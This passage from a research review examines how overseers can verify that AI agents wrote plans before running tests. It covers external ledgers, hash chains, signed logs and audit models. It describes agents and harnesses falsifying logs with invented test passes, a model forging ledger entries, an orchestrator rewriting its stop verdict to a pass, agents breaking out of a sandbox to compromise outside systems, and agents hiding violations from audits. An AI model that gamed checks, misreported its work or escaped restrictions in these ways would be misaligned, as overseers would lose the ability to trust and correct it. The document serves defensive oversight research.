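Proving a plan's date is of little use if the software doesn't follow the plan. Tallam's rule required the effect to appear in both model families tested, but the program that produced the verdict would have accepted an effect in just one. Tallam corrected the program 42 seconds after committing the verdict. The results passed under either rule, so the mistake didn't change the decision, but a reader who checked only the date of the rule would have missed the mistake.

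A rule that the plan must come first can also go unenforced. For *Pre-registered tests of solid-state-physics-inspired LLM compression*, the researchers wrote a program to block publication unless a plan had an earlier timestamp than the final experiment. They later discovered that nobody had connected it, and found no evidence that it had ever run. An overseer can test whether such a rule is enforced by trying to start an experiment without a plan.

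One solution to both problems is to make the plan an input that the software carries out. Zhang (2026), in *Hard to Fool*, built such a system for research on trading strategies. A language model proposes each strategy by filling in a fixed form, with fields such as when to trade and under what conditions, and can't supply its own code. A program that the model can't change then reads the form, runs the test and applies the pass criteria. Before the first proposal, the system hashes the criteria, the data and its software versions, and any change to them starts a new research campaign. The system also records every proposal, refusal, crash and result in a hash chain, and stops the campaign if somebody has edited, removed or reordered an entry.

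In the caching example, the form could have a field for each detail a useful plan needs, such as the measure. The harness would read these values from the dated plan, run the test and determine whether the change passed. If the plan specified average response time, the agent could not switch the measure to the response time of the slowest requests in its report without contradicting the harness's result.

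This makes the plan less flexible. In Zhang's system, nobody can test an idea that doesn't fit the form until a programmer extends the software. Errors in that software also affect every plan that uses it. One of Zhang's tests on Kalshi, a market where people bet on future events, appeared to succeed because it used trading volume from the period it was supposed to predict. Nobody could have found this mistake by checking the plan's date.

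Somebody also has to keep the plan itself, because a hash can confirm a copy but can't restore a lost file. In one of Zhang's campaigns, the software saved the final specification in a temporary location, and the file was gone by the time of the last test. Zhang reconstructed it and checked that it reproduced an earlier result to six decimal places. The system now stores the specification with the chain.

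### What a perfect chain leaves open

Even if the agent follows the whole timeline and every hash and timestamp is correct, it may still have run the test at 9:30 without recording it. Nakayashiki disclosed a pilot of 48 trials that came 58 seconds before the list of hashes, but the timestamps would have looked the same if the pilot had been kept secret. One remedy is to keep some of the data locked until the plan is final. Zhang's system opens its last set of data only once, after saving a receipt that nobody can withdraw. In one campaign, a strategy proposed by the language model had passed two earlier stages with Sharpe ratios (a measure of return relative to risk) of 2.94 and 3.34. On the locked data, its ratio was 0.26, and the system rejected it.

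Locked data are hard to supply because each set works only once for a given plan. In Zhang's system, even a crash uses up the set. For the caching test, new traffic is easier to get, but the overseer has to wait for it.

Another remedy is to look for missing entries. Brömme proposes a coverage ratio:

C = M / N_expected

N_expected is the number of events that should be in the record, and M is the number of those that are. If the harness must record every test, and the company's server counted three tests but the chain contains two, C = M/N_expected = 2/3. N_expected has to come from outside the chain, because otherwise an unrecorded test would be missing from both numbers. Someone must define in advance which events count, and C can't reveal a test on a machine that nobody was watching.

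An agent could also have five plans dated at 9:51, one for each measure, and show the overseer only the one that succeeded. A useless change would then pass as often as if the agent had chosen its measure after the test. The overseer can prevent this by accepting plans only from a single registry that keeps all of them, including the abandoned ones. *Inside the Trap* partly does this by listing the status of every registration the researchers completed, along with a design they replaced before registering it. Zhang's system counts every test and refuses near-copies of earlier proposals. At the second stage, it also makes the statistical threshold stricter according to how many strategies are left. The stricter threshold makes more real improvements fail, and refusing near-copies can block a useful variation.

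A securely dated plan may still be too vague to fail. A form with required fields helps, but an agent can still choose a criterion that almost any result would meet. The overseer could check for this by applying the criterion to two groups of users who both receive uncached answers. If the criterion is often met even though the groups were treated the same, it is too lenient. The check requires extra tests, and one comparison would not be enough to estimate how often the criterion gives a false success. Zhang found a similar fault in a search of 232 simple trading rules. The four that passed the first stage included both buying after a 20-day rise in price and buying after a 20-day fall. These two passed because the market was rising, and the rules that went on to the next stage failed there.

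Finally, a chain preserves false statements as reliably as true ones. After one of the original experiments, Nakayashiki found that the dated materials listed a supply contract as having three days left, when other details implied eleven. All the hashes matched because the mistake had been there from the start. Nakayashiki kept the original result, registered a corrected version of the experiment and ran another 900 trials. Making agents check the crucial note raised the share of correct decisions by 61 percentage points in the original experiment and by 73 points in the corrected one.

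Nakayashiki could find that mistake by reading the materials, but an overseer can't find a false entry about a past run that way. If the harness omits a failed test or records one that never ran, it will hash the false record like any other. Dai and colleagues tested this case, and the harness's own hash chain verified the false records. To find such an entry, somebody has to keep a separate record of the run and compare it with the harness's log.

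## Does it help if someone other than the agent keeps the record?

In most agent systems, the harness keeps the only full account of a run. If it leaves out a failed test, an overseer has no other record to check the log against. Dai and colleagues tried to solve this by having a party outside the agent and its harness keep a separate account of the same run. Their experiments concern false and altered logs, which are closely related to backfilling but not the same. Inspectors similarly compared nuclear workers' logs with door records.

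### What sixteen agent frameworks keep

Dai and colleagues first examined the source code of sixteen frameworks for running coding agents, including OpenAI's Codex and Google's Gemini CLI. None kept a record that an outsider could check without trusting the software that ran the agent. Three kept a log that their software could only add to, and one of those computed a checksum (a hash-like fingerprint) over its own log. In a finer ranking of the main session records, fourteen frameworks either had no lasting record or rewrote or deleted it in normal operation.

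A language model made these judgments and had to quote the file and line behind each one. A model from another company reached the same judgment on fifteen of the sixteen frameworks and gave the last one partial credit. Human annotators checked only that disputed case and agreed with the first model. The audit left out Claude Code, whose source code is not public.

Records can also be wrong when nobody has falsified them. In 19 of 28 runs with GPT-5.5, the harness SWE-agent left some of the model's tool calls out of the record. Of 412 calls, 37 (9%) were missing. The model had sent 21 of them in groups, which SWE-agent doesn't accept, and 14 contained a setting it rejects. The other two are unexplained. SWE-agent rejected nearly all the missing calls, so the records probably omit no completed work, but a reader can't see what the model tried or why it changed course. Among 365 unaltered records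 from all five harnesses in the study, 33 would mislead a reader, and nearly all of those were SWE-agent's.

The researchers tested whether a hash chain would help by adding one to the harness aider for the 28 runs in which they made it write false records. The chain verified all 28 records, even though each either lacked a reply from the model or ended with an invented report of passing tests.

### A ledger outside the harness

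A harness can write anything in its own log, but it can't get a reply without calling the model, or do any work without starting programs and changing files. Dai and colleagues kept a separate record at these two points. A proxy program forwards and logs every message to and from the model. The sandbox, the closed-off environment in which the agent works, logs every program that starts and every file that changes.

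The second writer saves both kinds of event in a ledger, a database table that allows new rows but not changes or deletions. It chains the rows with hashes and gets a timestamp for the latest one from a public service. A small program also copies the harness's record as it grows, which exposes any later edit to the original.

An agent can alter any log it can write to, so *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control* (2026) recorded its agents' actions outside the container in which the agents ran. Dai and colleagues applied the same separation to the harness. In their main test, the harness could reach the network only through the proxy and had no permission to add rows in the second writer's name. No connection by another route succeeded in any of the 84 runs.

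Software then compares the ledger with the harness's record, one unit at a time. A unit is a piece of the agent's text, the input to a tool call or a tool's output. A unit that appears only in the ledger is one the harness left out, while a unit that appears only in the record is one the harness added or rewrote. For example, aider's record ended with the invented report of passing tests, but the ledger contained no such reply from the model. Each log format needs 15 to 26 lines of rules for splitting it into units, and some need exemptions for text that a harness legitimately writes itself.

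The two checks caught all 28 false records that the hash chain had verified. The table shows the results on new records that the researchers altered in the same three ways as those in the reader test.

| Test | Altered records caught | Clean records flagged for additions or rewrites |
|---|---|---|
| Runs with DeepSeek V4 Pro, five harnesses | 109 of 115 | 1 of 115 |
| Runs with GPT-5.5, three harnesses, all rules fixed first | 64 of 66 | 0 of 84 |
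| Runs with GPT-5.5, two more harnesses, same rules | 52 of 56 | 0 of 56 |

These rates are far better than those of the human and model readers, most of whom noticed half of the alterations or fewer. But the single false alarm in the first row understates how often the check flags clean records, because the researchers added some exemptions after reading those records. With only the exemptions they had named beforehand, the check flagged 37 of the 115 clean records.

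The second row is stronger evidence, because the researchers fixed every rule and exemption before the runs. The separate check for omissions flagged 15 of those 84 clean records, correctly, since SWE-agent had dropped the calls. The rules were also strict enough to flag mismatched records. When the researchers compared 199 clean records with the ledger of a different run, the check flagged all 199.

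They also gave a language model the rules, the exemptions and the ledger, and asked it to add a false entry that the check would miss. None of its 65 attempts with new text worked, but all 35 that reused a genuine sentence from the record did, because the check only tests whether the ledger contains that sentence. A stricter rule fixed this and stopped all 50 attempts in a second round, but it wrongly flagged 2 of 21 clean records from the cline harness.

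### What the ledger can't see

A harness could give false results to the model as well as the overseer. To test this, Dai and colleagues ran 14 tasks with code that changed a failing test's output to a pass before it reached the model or the ledger's copy of the messages. But the sandbox also logged the exit code, the number a program returns to signal success or failure. There was a failing result to change in 11 of the runs, and the exit codes revealed the change in all 11. The same check flagged none of 14 honest runs.

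The last tool output of a run is harder to check, because the harness never sends it back to the model. One of the two alterations missed in the main test changed "FAILED" to "PASSED" in such an output. An exit code can reveal a false pass there, but it can't confirm the rest of the text, such as the five measurements from a caching test. The check for additions also doesn't cover the prompts that the harness writes.

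The operator, meaning whoever runs the sandbox, is a bigger problem, because an operator with full control of the database can remove its protections and rewrite the ledger. The company that provides the model may keep its own copies of the messages, which can be compared with the ledger. The researchers retrieved copies of all 708 calls from the main test, and every copy matched the ledger exactly. For the two harnesses they added later, the provider returned copies of only 426 of 584 calls. The provider's copies also can't confirm which programs ran or which files changed. When an AI company runs agents on its own models, it is both operator and provider, so a match between the two records is much weaker evidence.

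### Would the ledger expose a backfilled plan?

A record kept by someone other than the agent could probably help, but Dai and colleagues did not test this, so it is an inference from how the ledger works. In the caching example, the ledger would show the test program starting at 10:00, then the model's message containing the text of the plan at 10:40, followed by a change to the plan file. Software could check whether the pass criterion first appeared before the test started.

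The two existing checks would not flag a late plan. The agent did write the plan, and an honest harness would record that, so the record and the ledger would agree. The checks also test only whether each unit has a counterpart, not whether the units are in the same order. A harness that recorded true entries in the wrong order could apparently pass both. The 64 of 66 result is therefore no evidence that the system detects late plans, and someone would have to write a third check for order.

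If the harness's log is accurate and complete, that third check could use it alone. The ledger becomes useful when an overseer doubts the log. Either way, whoever runs the check has to know which program counts as the test. The check might miss an agent that ran the same measurements at 9:30 in a script called "warmup".

The ledger is also better evidence of order than of time. Each row's hash covers its position in the sequence but not its clock time. Only the operator has permission to edit the clock time, and the researchers say adding it to the hash would be a very small change. Position alone is enough to tell whether a plan came before a test in the same run, provided the second writer enters events as they happen. An overseer also needs the clock time to tell whether the plan came before something outside the run, such as an email approving it.

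### Signed logs attached to a commit

A reliable log is of little use if nobody can find it when a fault appears months later. In October 2026, Kainan and Hershman proposed Agentic Process Evidence, a way to attach session logs to finished work. They work for JFrog, which sells software for storing and releasing code.

In this design, a collector records each session, including the prompts, the agent's replies and its tool calls. When somebody commits the code, the collector writes a statement that identifies the commit and gives the location and hash of every session log behind it. The statement also lists the harness, the person responsible for the work and, where known, the models, tools and reviewers. The collector signs the statement and sends it to a registry. Before the company releases the code, a separate program called a gate fetches the statement, checks the signature and hashes,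 and blocks the release if anything is missing. On GitHub, the gate has to report a failure explicitly, because a skipped check counts as meeting a requirement.

Kainan and Hershman want the logs and the signing key kept outside the tools that the agent can call. This separates the log from the agent, but not necessarily from the harness. The collector can receive events from the harness, read the harness's transcript, or work as a proxy. Only a proxy produces an account that the harness did not write. With the other two methods, the signature protects the harness's version of events, much as aider's hash chain did.

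The paper acknowledges that a signature proves neither that the recorded events are true nor that the collector received every session. It describes the system's parts but reports no results from operating them, so nobody can yet say how often sessions would go missing or how often the gate would block good work. JFrog stands to gain if companies adopt such a system, which is another reason to want an independent test.

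The signature would not show whether the plan or the test came first, because the collector signs after both exist. The session log gives a time for each event, so a release gate could compare the two times, though the comparison would be only as reliable as the collector.

### Can more auditing lead to more concealment?

Keeping better records may change what agents do as well as what overseers can find. *When Does Randomized Oversight Align AI Agents That Can Conceal?* (Gans and Holden, 2026) presents an economic model of an agent that can break a rule and then hide it. The paper is theoretical and concerns misconduct in general, not plans written after the work.

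The basic reasoning fits in one line. Suppose an agent gains g by breaking a rule and pays a cost k to hide it. An audit happens with probability q, finds the violation with probability d, and leads to a penalty s. The agent's expected payoff from the violation is

g − k − q × d × s

Hiding the violation raises k and lowers d. The agent will follow the rule only if this payoff is negative for every way of hiding that is open to it, including not hiding at all. So the overseer needs

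q > (g − k) / (d × s)

for each of them.

In an invented example, the gain is 10, the penalty is 50, and an audit finds an open violation 90% of the time. The agent can give up 2 to reduce that chance to 20%.

| Chance of an audit | Payoff from an open violation | Payoff from a hidden violation | What the agent does | Chance of catching it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 7.75 | 7.5 | Breaks the rule openly | 4.5% |
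| 10% | 5.5 | 7 | Breaks the rule and hides it | 2% |
| 85% | −28.25 | −0.5 | Follows the rule | No violation to catch |

Doubling the audits from 5% to 10% more than halves the chance of catching this agent. The extra audits would still deter an agent with a gain of only 2.5, which would break the rule at 5% but follow it at 10%. Gans and Holden prove more generally that stronger auditing deters some violations, but agents that continue to violate hide more, and the chance of catching them can fall. An overseer who detects fewer violations after increasing audits therefore can't tell whether agents are behaving better or hiding better.

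Larger penalties can make up for rare audits. With a penalty of 500 instead of 50, auditing slightly more than 8% of runs would deter the agent in the table. A developer can set such a penalty in an agent's training objective more easily than a court can impose it on a person. But if hiding destroys all the evidence, d is zero and the payoff stays at 8 no matter how large the penalty is or how often audits happen. This is the best theoretical argument for keeping a record that the agent can't reach.

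A record kept by someone other than the agent is not enough on its own. Gans and Holden show that rare audits deter every type of agent in their model if the evidence survives, the agent can't learn in advance whether it will be audited, and the penalty can exceed the loss of the task's reward. They apply this to a July 2026 incident in which agents in OpenAI's internal cybersecurity tests broke out of their restrictions and compromised parts of the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The evidence of the main violation survived the agents' known attempts to alter it, but in Gans and Holden's analysis the other two conditions were not met. The agents expected to lose at most the credit for the task, which they could seldom earn legitimately. OpenAI had also fixed the grader in advance, which made it worthwhile for the agents to learn how it worked.

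The model assumes that an agent weighs gains against penalties and understands its chances of being audited. Gans and Holden acknowledge that a stated penalty does not necessarily change which action an agent prefers. An agent may write a plan late because it lost track of an instruction, or because it has learned that finished projects contain a plan. Such an agent may not respond to audits at all until training changes the habit.

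When evidence is easy to erase, the model's recommendation is to reduce the gain from misconduct, for example by giving an agent credit for stopping when it can't do a task properly. For process records, that would mean giving credit for an honest late entry. If an agent that writes "No plan existed when the test ran" gets a fresh test instead of a rejection, it has less to gain from pretending it had a plan.

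### What a second record costs

Dai and colleagues calculate that the ledger has to hold only about 1.08 times as much data as the records it checks. Their own version took 2.78 times as much, because two harnesses rewrite their whole log file at every step and the second writer kept every version. The proxy added about a thousandth of a second to each model call. These figures come from tasks of at most seven minutes, so they could be different for a run lasting days.

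Privacy is harder to protect when a second party holds a copy of the record. A full session log can contain customers' messages, passwords and private code, which could be stolen from either copy. A ledger that doesn't allow deletions may also conflict with a legal duty to erase personal data. Kainan and Hershman would let a company delete a log while keeping the signed statement about it, but an overseer could then no longer read the log to find out when the agent wrote its plan.

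Even when the agent can't reach the log, the overseer has to trust whoever holds it. *AI Agent Observability in Finance* (Ren, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) ranks evidence about trading agents by its source, with the agent's own explanation lowest, the firm's internal logs next, and records from outsiders such as exchanges and brokers highest. In the paper's fictional example, an agent believes it holds 3,000 shares but the broker's statement shows 2,800. Coding agents seldom have a broker, but the same principle can apply. In the caching example, a hosting company's traffic records might show when the test requests arrived, regardless of what the agent or its operator logged.

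Someone then has to read the record. *How reliably can AI audit AI?* (Hall and Thompson, 2026) describes an investigation of the Hugging Face incident by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. The agents had left about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long. The investigators relied on AI models to read them, spent roughly $400,000 on the analysis, and still had doubts about whether the models' reports were truthful.

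Giving a reader the ledger as extra material doesn't solve this. When Dai and colleagues gave it to their model readers alongside the harness's record, the share of runs in which the readers named the fault changed by two percentage points or less in the main set. Using fixed rules to compare the ledger with the harness's record worked much better. Ren and colleagues suggest a middle course, an auditing agent that works only from records it can't change and cites a record for every statement it makes.

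A first check that uses little compute can also decide which runs need a closer look. In *Efficient Auditing of Adversarial AI Agent Behavior from Agent Traces* (2026), a filter called a language model only when something looked suspicious. Compared with auditing everything, this used 82% fewer tokens in one simulated system and 86% fewer in another, and caught the same harmful actions. The filter triggered once in the first system and never in the second, so the reduction would be smaller if agents misbehaved often.

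People still have to deal with whatever the software flags. *Adaptive Enforcement with AI-Augmented Monitoring* (Jin, Sokol and Wagman, 2026) models regulators and firms and finds that flagged cases can overwhelm human reviewers, so the rate of false alarms matters as much as the rate of detection. In the tests with rules fixed first, the ledger's check for additions flagged none of the 140 clean records. If those runs count as independent, the true false-alarm rate could still be as high as about 2%. At that rate, a company with 10,000 runs a day could face 200 false alarms daily, as well as real but harmless gaps, such as where cline's records shorten long file contents.

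It also matters when someone reads the ledger. Data & Society (2026) studied people overseeing agents in a computational biology laboratory and concluded that auditing afterwards, monitoring during the work and setting limits beforehand are all necessary, but that each has shortcomings. Agents act quickly across many systems, so a small mistake can spread before anyone reads the log. A company could run the order check before it deploys the caching change, while a new test would still take little effort.

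## Does making agents write plans and tests first improve their work?

Requiring an agent to write a plan or a test first may improve its work, because it has to decide what counts as success before it starts. It may also make the work easier for an overseer to judge, because the agent can't fit the criterion to the result. Evidence for one benefit is not evidence for the other. In the caching example, writing the plan at 9:50 would not have made the service faster, but a useless change would have been more likely to fail the plan's criterion.

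Most experiments have tested only the first reason, by counting how many bugs agents fix when told to work in a certain order. They don't measure whether agents pass off late records as early ones, or whether early records help overseers make better decisions. *Test-Driven Approaches to Software Engineering with Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, warns that giving an agent tests, telling it to write tests first, and letting it use test results are different interventions that researchers should evaluate separately.

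### Measuring whether agents follow a plan

In *From Plan to Action*, Liu, Dehghan and colleagues (2026) analysed 21,120 trajectories in which GPT-5 mini, DeepSeek-V3, DeepSeek-R1 and Devstral-small tried to fix real software bugs using the SWE-agent harness. The standard plan in the models' instructions had four phases: read the relevant code, write a test that reproduces the bug, patch the code and validate the patch.

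Software assigned each action to a phase and then calculated three scores:

coverage = planned phases that occurred / planned phases

order = most planned phases that first occurred in the right sequence / planned phases

fidelity = planned phases / all phases that were planned or occurred

The overall score is the cube root of the product of the coverage, order and fidelity scores. An agent that writes the reproducing test before it reads the code, then patches and validates, scores 1 for coverage, 3/4 for order and 1 for fidelity, or 0.91 overall. An agent that reads the code, patches it and stops scores 1/2, 1/2 and 1, or 0.63 overall.

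These scores come from the trajectory, so an agent can't raise them by describing its work differently. But the order score depends only on the first time each phase occurs, so an agent could still get full marks if it wrote a token test first and the real one after the patch. Agents also received the plan with their instructions, so the study didn't measure when agents write plans of their own. A researcher could measure that the same way by treating "write the plan" and "run the test" as phases.

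### Does following the plan help?

Devstral-small and DeepSeek-R1 followed the plan more closely in runs that fixed the bug than in runs that failed. DeepSeek-V3 showed a difference in the same direction and GPT-5 mini a slight one in the opposite direction, but either could easily have been chance. GPT-5 mini often skipped the test to reproduce the bug when the bug was easy, and followed the plan more closely on hard bugs. An overseer who took a skipped phase as a sign of bad work would often have been wrong about GPT-5 mini.

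Experiments that change the plan are better evidence, because they don't depend on which bugs an agent finds hard. When Liu and colleagues removed the plan, all four models fixed fewer bugs. The drop was small for Devstral-small and GPT-5 mini, which took many of the same steps without being told. It was larger for the two DeepSeek models, even though they had followed the plan less closely. Repeating the plan every five steps helped all four models fix more bugs.

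The researchers also concluded that an incomplete plan is worse than no plan. This result depends partly on DeepSeek-R1, which sent the harness malformed tool calls in 349 runs when the plan left out the reproducing test. The result may therefore reflect one model's trouble with the harness more than a general effect of incomplete plans.

Changing the order made little difference. DeepSeek-V3 fixed 196 bugs when told to patch first and write the reproducing test afterwards, compared with 191 when the test came first. On the bugs where its results were stable across repeated runs, its success rate was 38% with the patch first and 38.3% with the test first. GPT-5 mini and Devstral-small did somewhat worse when told to patch first, but Devstral-small often still wrote the test first, so its result is weak evidence about the effect of the order.

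All four models are much less capable than the best current models, which may have less need for a plan. The standard plan was also less suited to harder work. Average compliance across all the plans was 13% lower on 31 bugs from SWE-bench Pro, a more difficult collection.

### Tests before or after the code

In test-driven development, a programmer writes a failing test, then writes just enough code to make it pass. *Dynamic Cogeneration of Bug Reproduction Test in Agentic Program Repair* (Cheng, Tufano and colleagues, 2026) compared writing the test first with writing the fix first on 120 bugs at Google. Gemini 2.5 Pro tried to fix each bug 20 times under each set of instructions, with at most 25 steps per attempt. A fix counted as correct if it passed a test that Google's developers had written and the agent had not seen.

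| Instruction | First edit was to a test | Patches with a correct fix | Correct fixes among patches whose own test failed before the fix and passed after it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Write the test first | 79% | 17% | 48% |
| Write the test last | 4% | 18% | 43% |
| Choose any order | 25% | 18% | 44% |

The first column covers only attempts in which the agent edited a file. The agents mostly obeyed, but when told to write the test first, about a fifth edited something else before it. When they could choose the order, they usually started with the fix.

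Telling agents to write the test first rather than last had almost no effect on how many fixes were correct. It may have made a passing test a slightly more reliable sign of a correct fix. Of the fixes that passed a suitable test, 48% were correct when the agent had been told to write the test first, compared with 43% when told to write it last. That gap is too small to be conclusive, because the instructions also affected which bugs got a suitable test. But among finished attempts with a correct fix, 54% of those by test-last agents also contained a test that worked with the developers' fix, compared with 33% of those by test-first agents.

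Google's reviewers strongly prefer a fix that comes with a test, because the test gives them more confidence in the patch. Google's system runs the test on the old code to confirm that it fails. This check works whether the agent wrote the test before or after the fix, so it gives the overseer some of the assurance that test-first work is meant to provide.

In *TDD-Agent*, Yu, Li and colleagues (2026) found a small benefit from writing tests first. On 224 programming problems, they compared the same prompt with and without an instruction to write tests before the solution. The instruction raised the success rate from 68.4% to 70.0% for GPT-5-mini, from 67.3% to 67.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2 and from 43.8% to 44.9% for a Qwen coding model. On 455 functions from real projects, writing tests before a single attempt at the code added 1.5 to 2.9 percentage points. Both experiments compared early tests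 with no tests, so they don't show that early tests are better than late ones.

*Teaching Agents to Code Reliably* (Mohsin, Kim and colleagues, 2026) includes strict test-driven development among the eight sets of working instructions it tests, but doesn't show whether it helps. The researchers had a Qwen coding model attempt each of 500 bugs from SWE-bench Verified eight times, once with each set. One set forbade writing any code except to make a failing test pass. Others told the agent to find the root cause or survey the whole project before editing. At least one of the eight runs fixed the bug in 305 cases (61%), more than any single set of instructions achieved. But the paper doesn't report how often the test-driven runs succeeded, or whether those agents wrote their tests first.

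In a more informative experiment from the same paper, the harness ran each agent's test with the patch and again without it, and gave no credit to a test that passed both times. It used the result to decide where the agent should search next. Agents fixed 52.8% of the bugs this way, compared with 46.8% for a method that used eight ordinary attempts per bug and took about twice as many steps in total. Without the run on the unpatched code, the rate fell to 47.4%. In this case the harness improved the work by checking what the test could detect, regardless of when the agent had written it.

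That check is needed because agents' own tests can be weak. Only about 24% of the repairs that passed the original model's tests were correct. Its median test contained no assertions, the statements that make a test fail when a result is wrong. After two rounds of training, the median test had 11 assertions, and about 42% of the repairs that passed were correct.

### A gate after every stage

Some workflows go further and require an approved document at each stage. Abdo and Brom (2026), in *A Gated Spec-Driven Workflow*, studied one they designed for Claude Code. The agent first writes a record of the main decision, then a specification, a plan and a list of tasks, and the user must approve each document before the next stage. A reviewing agent checks the documents against a fixed list of defects. An orchestrating agent then gives each task to another agent, with a list of files it may change.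 After each block of tasks, the orchestrator checks for changes to other files and should stop if it finds any.

Abdo and Brom examined nine projects from September and October 2026, including a numerical solver, two books and the paper itself. The agents completed 288 of 581 planned tasks. In the four projects with surviving reviews, the reviewing agent reported a defect serious enough to block approval in the first version of 15 of 20 documents. It often complained about unsupported technical claims, subjective success criteria and checks that nobody could run as written. An overseer would want to catch a vague criterion before the work begins. However, nobody verified how many of the complaints were right.

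The checks during the work were less reliable. The orchestrator reported undeclared changes in 11 of 247 checks. Six came from cloud file-syncing software, three from the orchestrator acting outside any task, mostly at the users' request, and one from a routine verification command. Only one came from an agent carrying out a task. The check stopped the work in four of the 11 cases. The orchestrator also recorded some undeclared changes as clean.

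In one case the orchestrator tried to alter its own log. It recorded a stop, then seconds later ran a script to change the verdict to a pass. The script edited the wrong row, so the original entry survived, but the agents still finished another block four minutes later. This attempt is closer to backfilling than most of the evidence on false reports. It was possible because the same agent ran the check, wrote the log and decided whether to continue.

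The study had no comparison group, so it can't show whether the gates improved the work. Abdo and Brom designed the workflow and were its only users, and Claude Code analysed logs it had written itself. The clearest benefit was that the agent could resume work after a session ran out of context. It did this in three projects, using the task list, the log and the approval marks on the documents. These records helped the agent continue even where they would have been weak evidence for an outsider.

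### Refusing to say "done"

A gate can also control what an agent may claim at the end. *Goal-Autopilot* (Deng, 2026) describes a harness that splits a goal into a series of steps, each with a check that a computer can run. The agent can report the job as done only if every check along the way has run and passed. Otherwise, the harness records a stall. Deng proves that a report of "done" must be true if the checks are accurate, no route to "done" bypasses them, and passing them all means the goal has been met.

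The third condition is the hardest to guarantee, because a model writes the plan. In an early trial, a weak model turned a request for a file called "hello.py" into checks for "hellopy.py". The agent passed those checks and reported success on the wrong file. Deng therefore added an audit that compares the plan with the goal before work starts, for example by checking whether the plan includes every file name the user mentioned.

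Deng compared the system with Reflexion and StateFlow on 70 tasks, using three models and five repetitions. Fifty of the tasks were real bugs from SWE-bench Lite.

| System | Runs with a false claim of success | Runs with a true claim of success | Share of success claims that were false |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal-Autopilot | 10 of 1,050 (0.95%) | 85 | 11% |
| Reflexion | 85 of 1,050 (8.10%) | 92 | 48% |
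| StateFlow | 263 of 1,050 (25.05%) | 293 | 47% |

An overseer could trust a success claim from Goal-Autopilot much more than one from the other systems. But Goal-Autopilot solved none of the SWE-bench Lite bugs within the ten-minute limit, and all five of its success claims there were false. It stalled in 928 runs overall, and in 866 of those the audit had rejected the plan before the agent did anything.

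This makes the cause of the improvement unclear. Deng treats the comparison with StateFlow as a measure of what the final gate contributes, because StateFlow also works through a series of steps but can finish without passing checks. However, the audit stopped 82% of Goal-Autopilot's runs before they began any work, so those runs could not make false claims about it. A fairer test would apply the same audit to both systems and compare only the runs that pass it. The audit also rejects good plans. In a smaller trial, it blocked 7 of 35 runs that would otherwise have produced correct work.

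### What enforced order costs

The most obvious drawback is extra work. At Google, agents told to write the test first took more steps than those told to write it last, because they had to run the test and repair its errors. Yu and colleagues' full system, which revises code and tests for up to ten rounds, made 23 model calls per task with GPT-5-mini, compared with 12 for a simpler harness. It solved many more tasks (78% against 61%), so the extra calls were probably worthwhile there. With DeepSeek-V3.2, the two systems made about the same number of calls.

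Reviewing the documents adds to token use. The reviewing agent in Abdo and Brom's study used at least 11.7 million tokens for 111 reviews. In the three projects with session transcripts, about three quarters of its tokens went on repeat reviews that the workflow hadn't requested. Half of the total went on reviewing documents again after a report with no blocking defects. Six of those 30 repeat reviews found a blocking defect in the revised document, so a strict limit of one review would have missed some defects.

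Plans also go out of date. Under one specification in the study, a book was to change only through planned tasks, but the authors edited it online while agents were working, so the approved documents no longer described every change to the book. One of these edits was in a chapter that a task was changing at the time, and the file check missed it because the chapter was already on the list of permitted files.

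Agents may also write a required document only to satisfy the requirement, as when Greenblatt's agents signed checklists without completing them. Even an accurate record may have no effect. In the same book project, an agent noted in four tasks that the text never referred to two of the figures. The orchestrator copied the note into the log each time, but nobody acted on it until the authors noticed the problem themselves.

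### Can an early plan lock in a mistake?

An agent has the least information about a problem when it starts, so a plan it must follow may commit it to a bad choice. Some of the experiments support this objection. In *From Plan to Action*, each of the four models fixed between 4 and 16 bugs only when it had no plan, not counting bugs with unstable results. In the cases the researchers inspected, the standard plan had led the agent to write a faulty test for reproducing the bug, and the agent then kept changing its patch to pass that test. Without the plan, it skipped the test and fixed the bug. The researchers warn that some of these fixes might have been in the model's training data.

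*From Runnable to Shippable* (2026) reports a similar problem in building web applications. Test-driven methods helped two agents that used the model MiniMax M3, but did not consistently help when the model was Qwen3.5. Qwen3.5 often misjudged the test results, so the agent repaired parts that already worked and used up its attempts before it reached the real faults.

Yu and colleagues used the 455 functions from real projects to measure the effect of freezing early tests. The table compares agents that could revise only their code with agents that could also revise their tests.

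| Method | GPT-5-mini | DeepSeek-V3.2 | Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revise the code, with no tests | 72.1% | 81.5% | 54.1% |
| Write tests first, then revise only the code | 70.1% | 79.6% | 57.4% |
| Write tests first, then revise both | 78.2% | 90.8% | 59.3% |

Two of the three models did slightly worse with frozen tests than with no tests. Letting the agent correct its tests improved success by 2 to 11 percentage points. If the only aim is better code, this is a good argument against freezing early tests.

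But an agent that can revise a test after its code fails can also fit the test to the code, which makes a pass weaker evidence that the code is correct. Most of the remaining failures in Yu and colleagues' system were programs that passed the agent's tests but failed the project's. The agent seldom discarded a valid test to protect faulty code. More often, the code and the tests reflected the same misunderstanding of the task. An overseer who sees only the final tests can't tell which ones the agent changed, or why.

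The usual reply to the lock-in objection is that dated amendments let an agent correct a bad choice openly. No experiment appears to have compared such amendments with frozen plans or silent revisions, so the case for them rests on the benefit of revision that Yu and colleagues measured and on the arguments for honest late entries.

The gated workflow's rules provided no way to change the task list once work had begun, but some orchestrating agents started adding numbered amendments, which the users approved. Abdo and Brom suggest making this an official procedure. Many of the undeclared changes came from users who asked for something directly, and a formal amendment would have recorded those requests.

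Amendments can also go wrong. In the book project, the orchestrator asked whether to keep a chapter's figures or replace them, and got an ambiguous reply. It took the reply as consent to replace them and added four tasks to the approved list. The reviewing agent objected that nobody had approved the tasks, but the orchestrator edited them and sent them out within two minutes. The authors later had the replacement reversed. The harness could have prevented this by refusing to run an added task until a person had approved its exact text.

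Even when an agent openly amends its plan, a change made after seeing the results also needs a fresh test. If the agent in the caching example switches its pass criterion to the slowest requests at 10:40, the overseer can see from the dated amendment that the agent already had the results.
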